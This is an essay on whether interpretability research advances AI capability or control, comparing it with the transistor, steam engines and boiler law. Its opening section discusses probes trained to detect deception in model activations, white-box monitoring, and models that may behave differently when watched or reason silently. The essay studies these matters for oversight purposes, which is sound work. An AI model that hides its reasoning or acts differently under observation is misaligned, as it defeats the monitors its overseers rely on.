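# Does understanding how AI works do more for its capability or for its control?

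## The question and how each case will be judged

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image generators and most other AI systems of the 2020s. Developers design the training process, but the network acquires its abilities from data, so a company can sell a system whose inner workings none of its engineers could describe. Many interpretability researchers took up the work to make AI safer. Someone who knows how a model produces its answers is more likely to notice that it misleads its users, or to predict what it will do in untested situations.

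The same knowledge is useful to an engineer who wants a stronger model. If she learns which part of a network handles a task, she can look for a design in which that part works better or costs less to run. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals. Its examples of these goals are more precise control and improved network design, so the definition covers both uses.

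Researchers still disagree about which of these uses will matter more. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the newest large survey of the field, centers on whether understanding how models work makes them safer. The record from AI alone is short, but scientists have explained many other working things, some of them a century or more ago, which is long enough to see who used the explanation and for what.

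### Three terms

Mechanistic understanding means knowing which parts and processes inside a thing produce its behaviour, well enough to predict what changing them would do. The ability to predict is the more important part of this definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes a mechanism, at its simplest, as a set of parts whose organised activities are responsible for some phenomenon. It also quotes a stricter condition from the philosopher James Woodward, that a model of a mechanism should let us see how the output would change if someone altered the parts. For example, the thermostat in an electric oven cuts the current once a sensor reaches the temperature on the dial. A cook who knows this can predict that if the sensor is bent against the heating element, the thermostat will cut the current too early and leave the bread underbaked.

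A capability gain is an improvement in what an artifact can do or how efficiently it does it. For example, adding a fan to an oven moves the hot air around so that two trays bake evenly at once.

A control gain is anything in engineering or law that improves people's ability to predict, check, limit or correct what an artifact does. A fuse that cuts the current when an oven's thermostat sticks is a control gain, and so is a law requiring such a fuse in every oven sold.

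Some improvements are hard to classify as either capability or control. Better brakes give a driver more control and also make it reasonable to drive faster. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2025), gives an AI example in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. The law requires lenders to be able to explain mortgage decisions, which keeps opaque models out of that business. A good method of explaining a model's decisions would allow it to be used there without changing what it can compute. Under the definitions above, that is a control gain, although the developer may well spend the extra income on a more capable successor. AI safety researchers call a capability gain that results from safety research a capability externality, after the economists' word for a side effect on people outside a transaction.

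### What researchers find inside a network

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. In the simplest kind of layer, the program multiplies the incoming list *x* by a table of weights *W*, adds another list *b*, and applies a simple function *f*, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero:

*h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*)

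The resulting numbers *h* are the layer's activations, which become the input to the next layer. Language models add other operations, most importantly attention, which moves information between the words of a text. The weights stay fixed while a model is in use, but the activations differ for every input. During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired output, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A large model ends up with billions of weights or more, none of which a person chose. Amodei compares the process to growing a plant, because the developer sets the conditions but the exact structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain.

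Anyone with access to the model can record its activations, but reading them is hard. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as rich in information about the model's computations but opaque to a human reader when presented as lists of raw numbers.

Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. In early work on image models, a feature could be a single neuron (one number in the list) that rose whenever the picture contained a car. Researchers could also see how such neurons fitted together. For example, the car neuron depended on wheel neurons that responded to the area below the car. In language models, Amodei recounts, his colleagues found a few neurons with a clear meaning, but the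 vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. Their explanation, which they called superposition, was that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

They borrowed a technique from signal processing, the sparse autoencoder, to undo the mixing. It rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few patterns from a very large dictionary. Anthropic used it to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so this set is far from complete. Researchers also haven't settled on which unit to study. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, argue that single neurons in language models are easier to interpret than earlier researchers assumed.

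Finding a feature shows only that a pattern and a concept go together. To learn whether the network uses the pattern, researchers change it and watch the model's behaviour. When Anthropic researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They have also traced chains of features, which they call circuits. When a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which combined with a feature for "capital" to produce the answer, Austin.

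Probes are a cheaper tool. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property, such as deception, from a model's activations. They collect activations from many examples, label each one as deceptive or honest, and fit a list of weights *w* and a number *c* so that the score

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *c*)

comes out near 1 for the deceptive examples and near 0 for the honest ones. Here *w* · *h* is a weighted sum of the activations and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations. If the deceptive examples all happened to concern money, the probe might have learned to recognise talk of money. Even a probe that works well may give a warning without revealing how the model produces the deception, which falls short of mechanistic understanding as defined above.

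Mechanistic interpretability aims at the fuller kind of knowledge. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and test those hypotheses. One of their examples is a small network that had learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, the mathematics of waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect.

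For years the most ambitious teams hoped to do the same for entire large models. But in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could help solve directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar move at Anthropic, towards research the team expects to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

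### Where the worry comes from

Well before interpretability had many practical uses, people in AI safety were asking whether it would speed up AI. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes the thinking of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI and later helped to found Anthropic. Olah wanted researchers to audit models before release and to design them deliberately, from an understanding of why they work, instead of trying many techniques and keeping whatever scored best. Hubinger wrote that this would probably speed up capabilities, but that Olah was willing to bet that the benefits would be larger.

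Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, gave the worry a more definite shape by naming three routes from interpretability to capability:

- **Direct insights.** An attempt to make a network easier to interpret might also make it more capable. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case in which this had happened. The nearest they could offer was a design change that made a network somewhat easier to interpret at almost no cost in performance.
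- **Motivation for new ideas.** A finding about how existing networks work can prompt somebody to design a better one. Here they had two examples, both papers whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's work on a component called the induction head had been a core motivation.
- **Tools that speed up development.** A developer who could reliably check whether a model had learned a certain concept would need fewer rounds of trial and error to train it in.

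They judged that, apart from the two papers, interpreting particular networks had led to very few capability gains, and that most advances had come from high-level ideas and trial and error. This did not reassure them much, because they thought a tool's power to improve models probably grows with its usefulness for safety. The short list of capability gains might only mean that interpretability did not yet work very well.

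The worry is based on an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named differential technological development in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because a ban would have to hold everywhere. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive, and sometimes in what order. He proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others, so that vaccines and diagnostics, for instance, arrive before new biological weapons. He considered an advance roughly neutral for security if it helped attack and defence equally.

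On this view, interpretability must advance control more than it advances capability. Suppose a dangerous kind of AI system is ten years away and adequate means of controlling it are twelve years away, which leaves two years of exposure. If a finding brought control forward by three years and the system by one, both would arrive in year nine and the gap would close. If the same finding brought the system forward by four years, the system would arrive in year six and the exposure would grow to three years, even though control would also arrive sooner. Barez and colleagues describe a related gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

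The idea is easier to state than to apply. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, accepts that flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft clearly reduce risk, but finds that well-informed people disagree sharply about many other technologies. A missile shield is meant to defend a country, but it might also make that country feel freer to strike first. Bostrom himself, in 2002, listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening because it could help manage the risks of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way now. Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, are more hopeful. They develop a similar approach for synthetic biology and AI that depends on foreseeing what a technology will do and changing when it arrives, and they conclude that both are sometimes possible.

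Nielsen suggests deeper historical surveys of which technologies had surprising consequences. History can show whether builders or inspectors have tended to get explanations first, and why, though it cannot settle what interpretability will do.

### Five questions for every case

Five of the eight cases come from outside AI: crystal detectors and the transistor, steam engines, recombinant DNA, metal fatigue in aircraft, and the drug thalidomide. The other three concern findings about attention heads in language models, reading models' internal states in audits and monitoring, and using those states in training. The same five questions apply to all eight cases.

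1. **Which came first: the working artifact, the explanation or the gain?** An explanation cannot have caused something that was already running when it appeared, though it may have caused later improvements. For neural networks the artifact came first. Sharkey and colleagues point out that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms behind a model's abilities, and in almost all cases do not. The harder part is dating the explanation, since scientists often reach a rough account decades before a correct one, and a rough account can be enough to guide an engineer.

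2. **Would the gain have come without the explanation, and how much later?** What would have happened without a finding, and when, is the counterfactual. If a finding brought an invention forward by two months, it deserves little credit or blame for it, however often later authors cite it. The evidence is always indirect. It helps to know whether other people reached the same result by trial and error, or how close rivals were. The two papers that Hobbhahn and Chan found illustrate the problem: their authors confirmed that interpretability had motivated them, which leaves open how long they or somebody else would have taken without it.

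3. **Did control need the mechanism, or only testing?** Black-box testing means judging a thing by its inputs and outputs alone. It can go a long way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the gas law says heated balloons always expand without explaining why, and for anyone who merely wants to keep balloons from bursting, the law is enough. Testing is weaker where the thing under test may behave differently when somebody is watching. Amodei likens it to finding out whether a man is a terrorist by asking him. The alternative for AI is white-box monitoring, which means watching a model's activations for signs of trouble while it runs. Lindsey reports growing concern at Anthropic that black-box methods will catch less as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems in this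 silent way. An intermediate answer is possible too, because a probe looks inside the model and can be useful to a monitor who has no account of the mechanism.

4. **Who had reason to use the finding?** A discovery that would serve builders and inspectors equally well will still help builders more if there are more of them, or if they have more money. Hobbhahn and Chan observe that most people who work on machine learning do not have safety as their aim, so a paper that reaches a wide audience reaches mostly readers who want better models. The two groups can also share an employer. Amodei wants interpretability for safety, and he also writes that Anthropic will try to apply it commercially to gain an advantage over competitors. In the older cases the people with a reason to want control include regulators and accident investigators, and it matters whether they had any power to act on what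 they learned.

5. **How many years passed before somebody used it?** If control uses usually take decades, their absence in a young field proves little. Delay also matters because the artifact keeps changing in the meantime. In 2025 Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced AI within five to ten years, and warned that extremely powerful systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. A delay that would have been harmless for an aircraft type in service for thirty years could make a finding about one generation of AI models useless for the next.

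The eight cases were chosen to have different outcomes. In some, explanation led to large capability gains. In others, it mostly helped with control, or people had gained control long before anyone could explain what they were controlling. Because of this selection, counting the cases on each side would not tell us how often scientific explanations in general help builders or inspectors.

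## Crystal detectors and the transistor

A radio wave produces a current in an aerial that alternates far too fast to drive headphones. Early radio sets solved this with a crystal detector, a chip of a mineral such as galena (lead sulfide) with a fine wire pressed against it. Current flowed through the contact much more easily in one direction than the other, an effect called rectification, and the resulting one-way current could drive the headphones.

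People used these detectors for decades before anyone could explain them. *History of Semiconductor Research* (Pearson and Brattain, 1955) traces the effect to 1874, when Ferdinand Braun observed it at contacts between metals and sulfides. Around 1904, several experimenters found that such contacts detected radio waves well. They learned by experience that silicon made the most stable detectors and galena the most sensitive. Vacuum tubes displaced the crystals around 1915. In the 1920s, manufacturers began to sell larger rectifiers made of copper oxide or selenium for uses such as battery chargers, but they still relied heavily on craft. According to *How Europe Missed The Transistor* (Riordan, 2005), nobody fully understood the radio detector until the late 1930s.

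### Bands, doping and junctions

In 1931 the British physicist A. H. Wilson used quantum mechanics to explain how semiconductors such as galena and silicon carry current. The electrons in a crystal can have only certain ranges of energy, called bands. In a semiconductor, the electrons that bind the atoms together fill one band completely. A full band carries no net current, because for every electron moving one way another moves the opposite way, and the band has no vacant states that would let the balance shift. The next band up, separated from the full one by a gap, is almost empty.

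An electron that gains enough energy from heat or light to cross the gap can move through the crystal, and it leaves behind a vacancy called a hole. A neighbouring electron can fill the hole and leave a new one where it was, so the hole travels through the crystal like a positive particle. This explained why earlier measurements in magnetic fields had suggested that the charges moving through copper oxide were positive.

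Impurities change the number of charges that can move. A silicon atom has four outer electrons and shares them with four neighbours. A phosphorus atom in its place has five, and room temperature is enough to free the extra one. A boron atom has only three, which leaves a hole. Adding such atoms deliberately is called doping. Doped silicon is n-type if it has surplus electrons and p-type if it has surplus holes.

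Very little impurity is needed. The conductivity σ of n-type silicon is approximately

σ = *e* *n* *μ*

where *e* is the charge of an electron, *n* the number of free electrons per cubic centimetre, and *μ* their mobility, meaning how fast they drift in a given electric field. Pearson and Brattain give pure silicon a resistivity (the inverse of conductivity) of 230,000 ohm-centimetres at about room temperature. It has about 5 × 10²² atoms per cubic centimetre, and its electrons have a mobility of 1,300. If phosphorus replaces one silicon atom in 100 million, *n* becomes 5 × 10¹⁴, and

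σ = (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹) × (5 × 10¹⁴) × 1,300 ≈ 0.104

The resistivity is then about 9.6 ohm-centimetres, so this trace of phosphorus has made the silicon conduct roughly 24,000 times better.

It has also made holes very scarce. At a given temperature, the number of electrons multiplied by the number of holes stays constant, so when one rises the other falls. In this example there are about a billion electrons for every hole. Physicists call the scarcer charges minority carriers. Pearson and Brattain, who had worked on semiconductors since the early 1930s, admit that they and most others in the field overlooked minority carriers, which the transistor turned out to depend on.

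Wilson's theory did not explain why a contact rectifies. Some theorists proposed that electrons tunnelled through a very thin barrier at the surface, but by their calculations the current would flow easily in the wrong direction. In the late 1930s Nevill Mott in England, Walter Schottky in Germany and Boris Davydov in the Soviet Union independently worked out a better explanation. When a metal touches n-type material, electrons leave the region near the surface, and the impurity atoms there keep a positive charge. This creates an energy barrier about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Electrons can't tunnel through a barrier that thick, so they have to climb over it. Applying a voltage in one direction lowers the barrier for electrons leaving the semiconductor, and reversing the voltage raises it. At room temperature, lowering the barrier by a tenth of a volt lets about 55 times as many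 electrons across.

A junction between n-type and p-type material rectifies for a similar reason. Electrons spread from the n side into the p side, and holes spread the other way, until the charge they leave behind forms a barrier large enough to stop the flow. An outside voltage raises or lowers this barrier.

### Purer crystals

Pearson and Brattain estimate that physicists took about fifteen years to see everything that followed from Wilson's theory. The materials caused part of the delay. Most experiments of the 1930s used copper oxide and selenium, which are complicated and hard to control. Bardeen (1956) recalled in *Semiconductor research leading to the point contact transistor* that when measurements disagreed with theory, nobody could tell whether the theory or the sample was at fault. Riordan writes that many people even mistook silicon and germanium for metals because the samples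 contained so many impurities.

Researchers began purifying semiconductors to improve a device. In the 1930s they turned to very short radio waves, which ordinary vacuum tubes handled poorly, and went back to the crystal detector. George Southworth of Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, searched a New York radio market for old silicon detectors. Around 1935 his colleague Russell Ohl asked chemists and metallurgists for purer silicon. One of their ingots came out n-type at one end and p-type at the other, because impurities separate as molten silicon freezes. Ohl found that a slice across the boundary was an excellent rectifier and produced a large voltage when exposed to light. Davydov had already suggested in a theoretical paper that such a boundary would rectify, but few people had noticed.

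Radar receivers needed crystal detectors, which made purifying semiconductors urgent. By the end of the Second World War, laboratories could make germanium with about one stray electron-donating atom in 100 million. Bardeen credited the transistor equally to the theory of the 1930s and the purer materials of the 1940s.

### How much theory contributed to the transistor

People often cite the transistor as an example of science leading to invention. Scholars have tried to count how often that happens, but the Bell Labs notebooks show in more detail what science contributed in this one case.

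Bell Labs wanted a solid device that could amplify a signal, as a vacuum tube does. In April 1945 the physicist William Shockley proposed what we now call a field-effect transistor, in which a voltage on a metal plate changes the number of charges in a thin film of semiconductor and so controls the current through it. Every test failed, even though the predicted effect in some tests was more than a thousand times the smallest the instruments could detect. In March 1946 John Bardeen proposed that electrons were getting trapped at the surface, in what are called surface states, where they could carry no current and shielded the material underneath. Charges also moved poorly through the films, which accounted for part of the shortfall. The group made surface states its main subject.

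Heinrich Welker, a physicist in the German radar programme, had thought of much the same device early in 1945, and his tests failed in the same way. He had no explanation and went back to other research. Bardeen's theory of why the device failed therefore seems to have made a difference to what Bell Labs did next.

Riordan and Hoddeson's *Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors* (1997) uses the notebooks to reconstruct the less orderly work that followed. In November 1947 the experimenter Walter Brattain, following a suggestion by the chemist Robert Gibney, found that a conducting liquid on the semiconductor overcame the shielding. He and Bardeen soon had an amplifier, but it was too slow to be useful. To replace the liquid, Brattain deposited gold on a piece of germanium, expecting a thin layer of oxide to insulate the two. A mistake in his procedure left the gold touching the germanium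 directly. On 15 December, he and Bardeen found that a positive voltage on the gold increased the current at a nearby metal point, the opposite of what they had expected.

Bardeen realised that holes were flowing from the gold into the germanium and on to the point. He judged that the device would amplify if the two contacts were only about a twentieth of a millimetre apart. Brattain wrapped gold foil around the edge of a plastic wedge, slit the foil along the edge and pressed it onto the germanium. This point-contact transistor worked on 16 December 1947. In his Nobel lecture, Bardeen said that nobody had anticipated the transistor's principle when the programme started.

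Others had seen the same effect. Ralph Bray, a graduate student at Purdue University, noticed early in 1947 that the resistance around a metal point on germanium was much lower than theory predicted. He realized that holes explained this only after reading Bardeen and Brattain's paper. Riordan and Hoddeson think Purdue might well have invented the transistor first if its physicists had made that connection. Bray (1997) revisited why they had not, after a lecture by Bardeen impressed on him how much chance had been involved. While working on German radar during the war, Herbert Mataré had seen one metal point influence another. He and Welker later worked together near Paris and had a reliable amplifier in June 1948, before Bell Labs announced its own. Mataré got consistent results only after Welker made larger and purer pieces of germanium.

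Three groups with purified germanium found the same effect within a few years, and at least one of them was not looking for an amplifier. Purification therefore seems to have been the most important condition for the point-contact transistor. Theory helped people recognise what they had seen, which the Purdue group failed to do. Theory's contribution is hard to isolate completely, because the physicists in Paris also knew the barrier theory.

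Shockley's next device is a stronger example of design from theory. On 23 January 1948 he described a transistor with no metal points, consisting of a thin p-type layer between two n-type layers. A small positive voltage on the middle layer lowers the barrier at its edge, and electrons flow in from one of the n-type layers. If the middle layer is thin enough, most of them cross it before they meet a hole, and the other n-type layer collects them. This lets a small signal control a large current. The design required electrons to travel through material full of holes, and nobody at Bell Labs had yet shown that minority carriers could do this. Shockley kept the idea from nearly all his colleagues until 18 February, when John Shive reported a transistor with its contacts on opposite faces of a sliver of germanium. Shive did not know about Shockley's design, but the holes in his device had to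 be passing through the interior of the germanium.

Even then, Shockley's theory was not enough to produce a working device. His colleague Gordon Teal argued for making transistors from single crystals, in which minority carriers survive 20 to 100 times longer than in material made of many small grains. Shockley ignored him. Teal got some support from another manager late in 1949, and he and Morgan Sparks made the first practical junction transistor in April 1950. Riordan and Hoddeson report that the point-contact transistor had almost no commercial impact in its first ten years, while the junction transistor and its successors created an industry. Bell Labs had struggled with noise and instability in the point-contact device. The junction transistor behaved more predictably and was easier to mass-produce, so a better understanding of the mechanism brought some control as well as capability.

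### Predicting when a chip will fail

The larger gain in control came from separate research into why electronic parts break down. Ebel (1998), in *Reliability physics in electronics*, attributes this research to pressure on the early military microelectronics industry to make more reliable parts. Bernstein and Nicholls (2013), in *Celebrating fifty years of physics of failure*, say it began in 1962 at the US Air Force's Rome Air Development Center.

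Its best-known result concerns the thin aluminium lines that connect the transistors on a chip. In 1966 four companies independently found cracks in these lines, according to Rovitto's *Electromigration Reliability Issue in Interconnects for Three-Dimensional Integration Technologies*. The main cause was electromigration. When the current is dense enough, the moving electrons push metal atoms along. Gaps open where atoms leave, and whiskers of metal grow where they pile up, so a line may break or touch its neighbour.

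Black (1968), in *Metallization Failures in Integrated Circuits*, a report by a Motorola engineer for the Rome centre, gave a formula for how long a line lasts. He reasoned that the rate at which metal moves depends on the number of passing electrons and on the extra momentum of each. Both are proportional to the current density *J*, which is why *J* appears squared. The rate also depends on how many atoms have enough heat energy to leave their places. The mean time to failure is therefore

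MTF = (1 / *AJ*²) × exp(*E* / *kT*)

Here *A* is a constant for the film, *E* the energy an atom needs to move, *T* the temperature in kelvins and *k* Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin.

Black heated batches of lines and ran heavy currents through them. In one test, coarse-grained aluminium with an *E* of 0.84 electronvolts lasted 63 hours on average at 1.37 million amperes per square centimetre and 206 °C. The formula gives an estimate for the same film at 200,000 amperes and 125 °C:

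- The lower current multiplies the lifetime by (1.37 / 0.2)², or about 47.
- The lower temperature multiplies it by exp[(0.84 / *k*) × (1/398 − 1/479)], or about 63.
- The lifetime is 63 hours × 47 × 63, or about 187,000 hours, which is 21 years.

The same calculation for one of Black's fine-grained films, with an *E* of 0.48, gives only about 15 months. Atoms move more easily along the boundaries between grains, and a fine-grained film has more of these boundaries. Black found that a glass coating also helped, apparently because it kept atoms from moving along the surface. So engineers could choose a better film as well as predict the life of the one they had. Design guidance from NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering command, caps current density at 200,000 amperes per square centimetre for bare aluminium and 500,000 for aluminium under glass.

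Black's physics was partly wrong. Electromigration moves metal in proportion to the current density, not its square, and theorists took several more years to explain why lifetimes still followed the square. Black (1969) acknowledged in *Electromigration* that much of the process was still unknown. Engineers now usually fit the exponent to their own tests. This still uses more knowledge of the mechanism than black-box testing does, but it shows that a partial account, checked against measurements, can be enough for control.

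### The five questions

1. **Which came first?** The detector came decades before its explanation. The transistor came after band theory and barrier theory, although its inventors worked out the role of minority carriers only while they were building it.

2. **Would the gain have come anyway?** The point-contact transistor would have arrived about six months later, from Paris. The junction transistor probably didn't depend on Shockley personally, since Bardeen later said that he and Brattain had planned to work on it next. It is much harder to see how anyone would have designed it without knowing about minority carriers.

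3. **Did control need the mechanism?** Testing alone would have shown that lines failed, but waiting twenty years for a result is no use to a chip designer. Shorter tests at high heat are informative only if the same process causes failure in normal use. In the copper wiring of later chips, for instance, tests above 300 °C can mislead because atoms start to move by a different route. The mechanism also gave engineers a reason to change the grain of the metal. But this was knowledge about atoms moving in metals, and the band theory behind the transistor contributed little to it.

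4. **Who had reason to use the finding?** A telephone company wanted amplifiers and the armed forces wanted radar. Shockley (1956), in *Transistor technology evokes new physics*, said openly that the aim of making useful devices had strongly influenced his choice of research. Control had a powerful customer as well, because the military bought the parts and suffered when they failed.

5. **How long did it take?** Sixteen years passed between Wilson's theory and the first transistor, and a little over two between Shockley's design and a working device. Black's equation came about twenty years after the transistor. It came only two years after the four companies found the cracks, however, so much of the delay was the time it took for chips with this problem to exist.

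## Steam engines, heat theory and boiler safety law

Unlike the transistor, which followed the theory of semiconductors by sixteen years, the steam engine came more than a century before the theory of heat that explains it. Thomas Newcomen built his first engine in England in 1712, and in 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first general account of how heat produces work. That theory concerns how much work an engine can get from its fuel. Whether the boiler will burst depends on the strength of iron and the water level, which other people studied for other reasons.

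### Watt and latent heat

In Newcomen's engine, steam filled a cylinder under a piston, and a spray of cold water condensed it. This left a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The spray also cooled the cylinder, so much of the next charge of steam condensed on the walls before it did any work.

Engineers made large gains by measurement alone. The English engineer John Smeaton tested engines systematically. According to *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021), an engine he built in 1775 produced 72 horsepower, compared with 60 from its predecessors combined. It burned about 60% as much coal, so it got about twice the power from each ton.

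James Watt saved more coal by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which stayed cold while the cylinder stayed hot. Engineers compared engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. Pole (1844), in *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine*, puts the duty of the old engines at about 7 million, Smeaton's improved engines at 40 or 50% more, and Watt's at an average of 17 to 20 million.

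Watt's idea for the separate condenser may have come from science. His friend Joseph Black, a Scottish chemist, had discovered latent heat, the large amount of heat that water absorbs as it turns to steam without getting any hotter. Boiling away a pound of water takes as much heat as bringing about six pounds of cold water to the boil. Black told his students that this knowledge had suggested the idea to Watt, and Crawford (2018) also argues that it led directly to the condenser.

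In *History of the origin of Mr Watt's improvements on the steam-engine*, Watt denied that Black's theory of latent heat led him to the separate condenser. He had already measured how much steam a small engine used at each stroke, and how much cold water it took to condense it, before Black explained why so little steam heated so much water. Watt wrote that the theory only helped him calculate quantities, and that he had reasoned from two familiar facts: steam condenses on anything cold, and water in a vacuum boils well below its usual temperature. The cylinder therefore had to be cold at every stroke to produce a good vacuum, but hot to save steam. Watt resolved this conflict by condensing the steam in a second vessel.

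Watt was defending his own credit here, but Black had himself testified in a patent case that Watt was the sole inventor, and the reasoning works without latent heat. Watt did not need a theory of heat to understand the engine's mechanism. He knew which part wasted the steam and what would happen if the steam condensed elsewhere.

### Cornwall's published figures

The next large gain came from the tin and copper mines of Cornwall, which had to bring their coal from Wales by sea. Cornish engineers raised the steam pressure and shut the inlet valve early in the stroke, so the steam already in the cylinder kept pushing the piston as it expanded. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* attributes their success largely to a monthly publication, *Lean's Engine Reporter*. From 1811 it published the duty of the county's pumping engines and details of how each one worked. Engineers could see which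 designs did best, copy them and try small changes.

The investors who paid for the arrangement usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the county. Engineers worked from job to job, and a good figure in the *Reporter* advertised their skill. Engineers largely stopped taking out patents. Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.4% before 1813 to 0.9% in the four decades after, when its engineers developed their best engines. Duty rose quickly until about 1846.

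The available theory was of little help, and outside Cornwall it was a hindrance. Cornish engineers were reporting more than double the duty of the best Watt engine. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer told the Institution of Civil Engineers that these figures had to be exaggerated, because he had calculated from the theory of caloric, which treated heat as a fluid, that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million.

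### The Carnot limit

Carnot also thought of heat as a fluid, but he asked the better question of how much work any engine could get from heat passing from a hot body to a cold one. The German physicist Rudolf Clausius corrected the theory in 1850 by showing that part of the heat turns into work and only the rest reaches the cold body. The Scottish engineer William Rankine put the results into a form that engine designers could use.

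Suppose an engine takes heat *Q*₁ from a boiler at temperature *T*₁ and gives up heat *Q*₂ to a condenser at *T*₂, with both temperatures in kelvins. The work it does is *Q*₁ − *Q*₂. In an ideal engine, which could run backwards without loss, the two amounts of heat are proportional to the temperatures, so the share of heat that becomes work is

efficiency = 1 − *T*₂ / *T*₁

No engine can be more efficient than an ideal engine working between the same two temperatures. If one were, it could drive the ideal engine in reverse as a refrigerator, and together they would move heat from cold to hot without using any fuel, which never happens.

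With a boiler at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 40 °C (313 K), the limit is 1 − 313/373, or 16%. At nearly five times atmospheric pressure, water boils at about 150 °C (423 K), and the limit rises to 26%, which explains why high pressure saved coal in Cornwall. A bushel of good coal weighed about 94 pounds and released roughly a billion foot-pounds of heat, so even the cooler boiler could in principle have reached a duty of 160 million, nearly four times Palmer's supposed limit.

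Rudolf Diesel, a German engineer, began with heat theory. In 1893 he proposed an engine that would compress air until it was hot enough to ignite the fuel, then burn the fuel at a nearly constant temperature, as Carnot's ideal cycle requires. This called for pressures of up to 250 atmospheres, and friction would have consumed most of the work. Diesel therefore gave up the constant temperature but kept the high compression. By 1897 his engine was turning about 26% of the fuel's heat into work, well above any steam engine of the day. Theory had led him to the design, but it took years of workshop trials to make the engine run, as with Shockley's junction transistor.

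### What the Franklin Institute tested

High pressure also made small, cheap engines powerful, which mattered more than saving fuel on American rivers, where wood was plentiful. Steamboats there ran at high pressure from early on, and their boilers often exploded. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, cite an estimate of 3,270 deaths in the United States between 1816 and 1848.

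In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis and killed perhaps sixty people. The Treasury then paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, in what historians consider the first federal grant for scientific research. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* gives the opening budget as about $1,500. The physicist Alexander Dallas Bache and his colleagues built a small boiler with glass walls and a larger one of iron, and they burst others in a quarry. They tested several popular beliefs:

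- Some engineers thought that hot iron split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. The team found that water did not decompose in this way inside a boiler.
- Another theory held that water injected into a boiler full of very hot steam would flash into vapour and burst it. The pressure actually fell, and it fell further when the team injected more water.
- Steamboat men believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. In the quarry, a slow increase burst a boiler just as violently.
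- French law required plugs of an alloy that would melt if a boiler overheated. The team found that steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy, which changed its melting point. Bache's remedy was to enclose it in a tube.

They also confirmed that metal left uncovered by water grew weaker as it heated and cooled. A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, measured how iron and copper lost strength at high temperatures. The reports of 1836 and 1837 recommended inspecting and certifying boilers, setting minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalizing violations.

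### Stress in a boiler shell

Elementary mechanics shows why slow pressure is enough. Imagine cutting a cylindrical boiler in half lengthwise. The steam pushes the halves apart with a force equal to its pressure *p* times the diameter *D* times the length. Two strips of wall, each of thickness *t*, hold them together. The stress in the wall, called hoop stress, is therefore

σ = *pD* / 2*t*

Langlois and colleagues describe a typical riverboat boiler as 42 inches across, with wrought-iron walls a quarter of an inch thick. At 110 pounds per square inch (psi) the stress is

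σ = (110 × 42) / (2 × 0.25) = 9,240 psi

At 200 psi it is 16,800. Cold wrought iron of good quality broke at around 50,000 psi, but a single row of rivets left the seam with little more than half of that, perhaps 28,000. A sound boiler at 200 psi thus had a margin of about 1.7. If low water let part of the wall overheat until it kept only a quarter of its strength, it would fail at about 150 psi, without any rise in pressure. (The flues, the tubes that carried hot gas through the water, failed differently, by collapsing inward.)

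None of this required Carnot. Builders could calculate a boiler's strength without knowing what heat was.

### Two steamboat laws

The Senate passed a steamboat bill in January 1838, but the House of Representatives resisted it until April, when the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The law that Congress then passed required inspections twice a year but set no standard for them. Inspectors' income came from a $5 fee paid by the owner of each boat they examined, and many did only cursory inspections. The law also treated any explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

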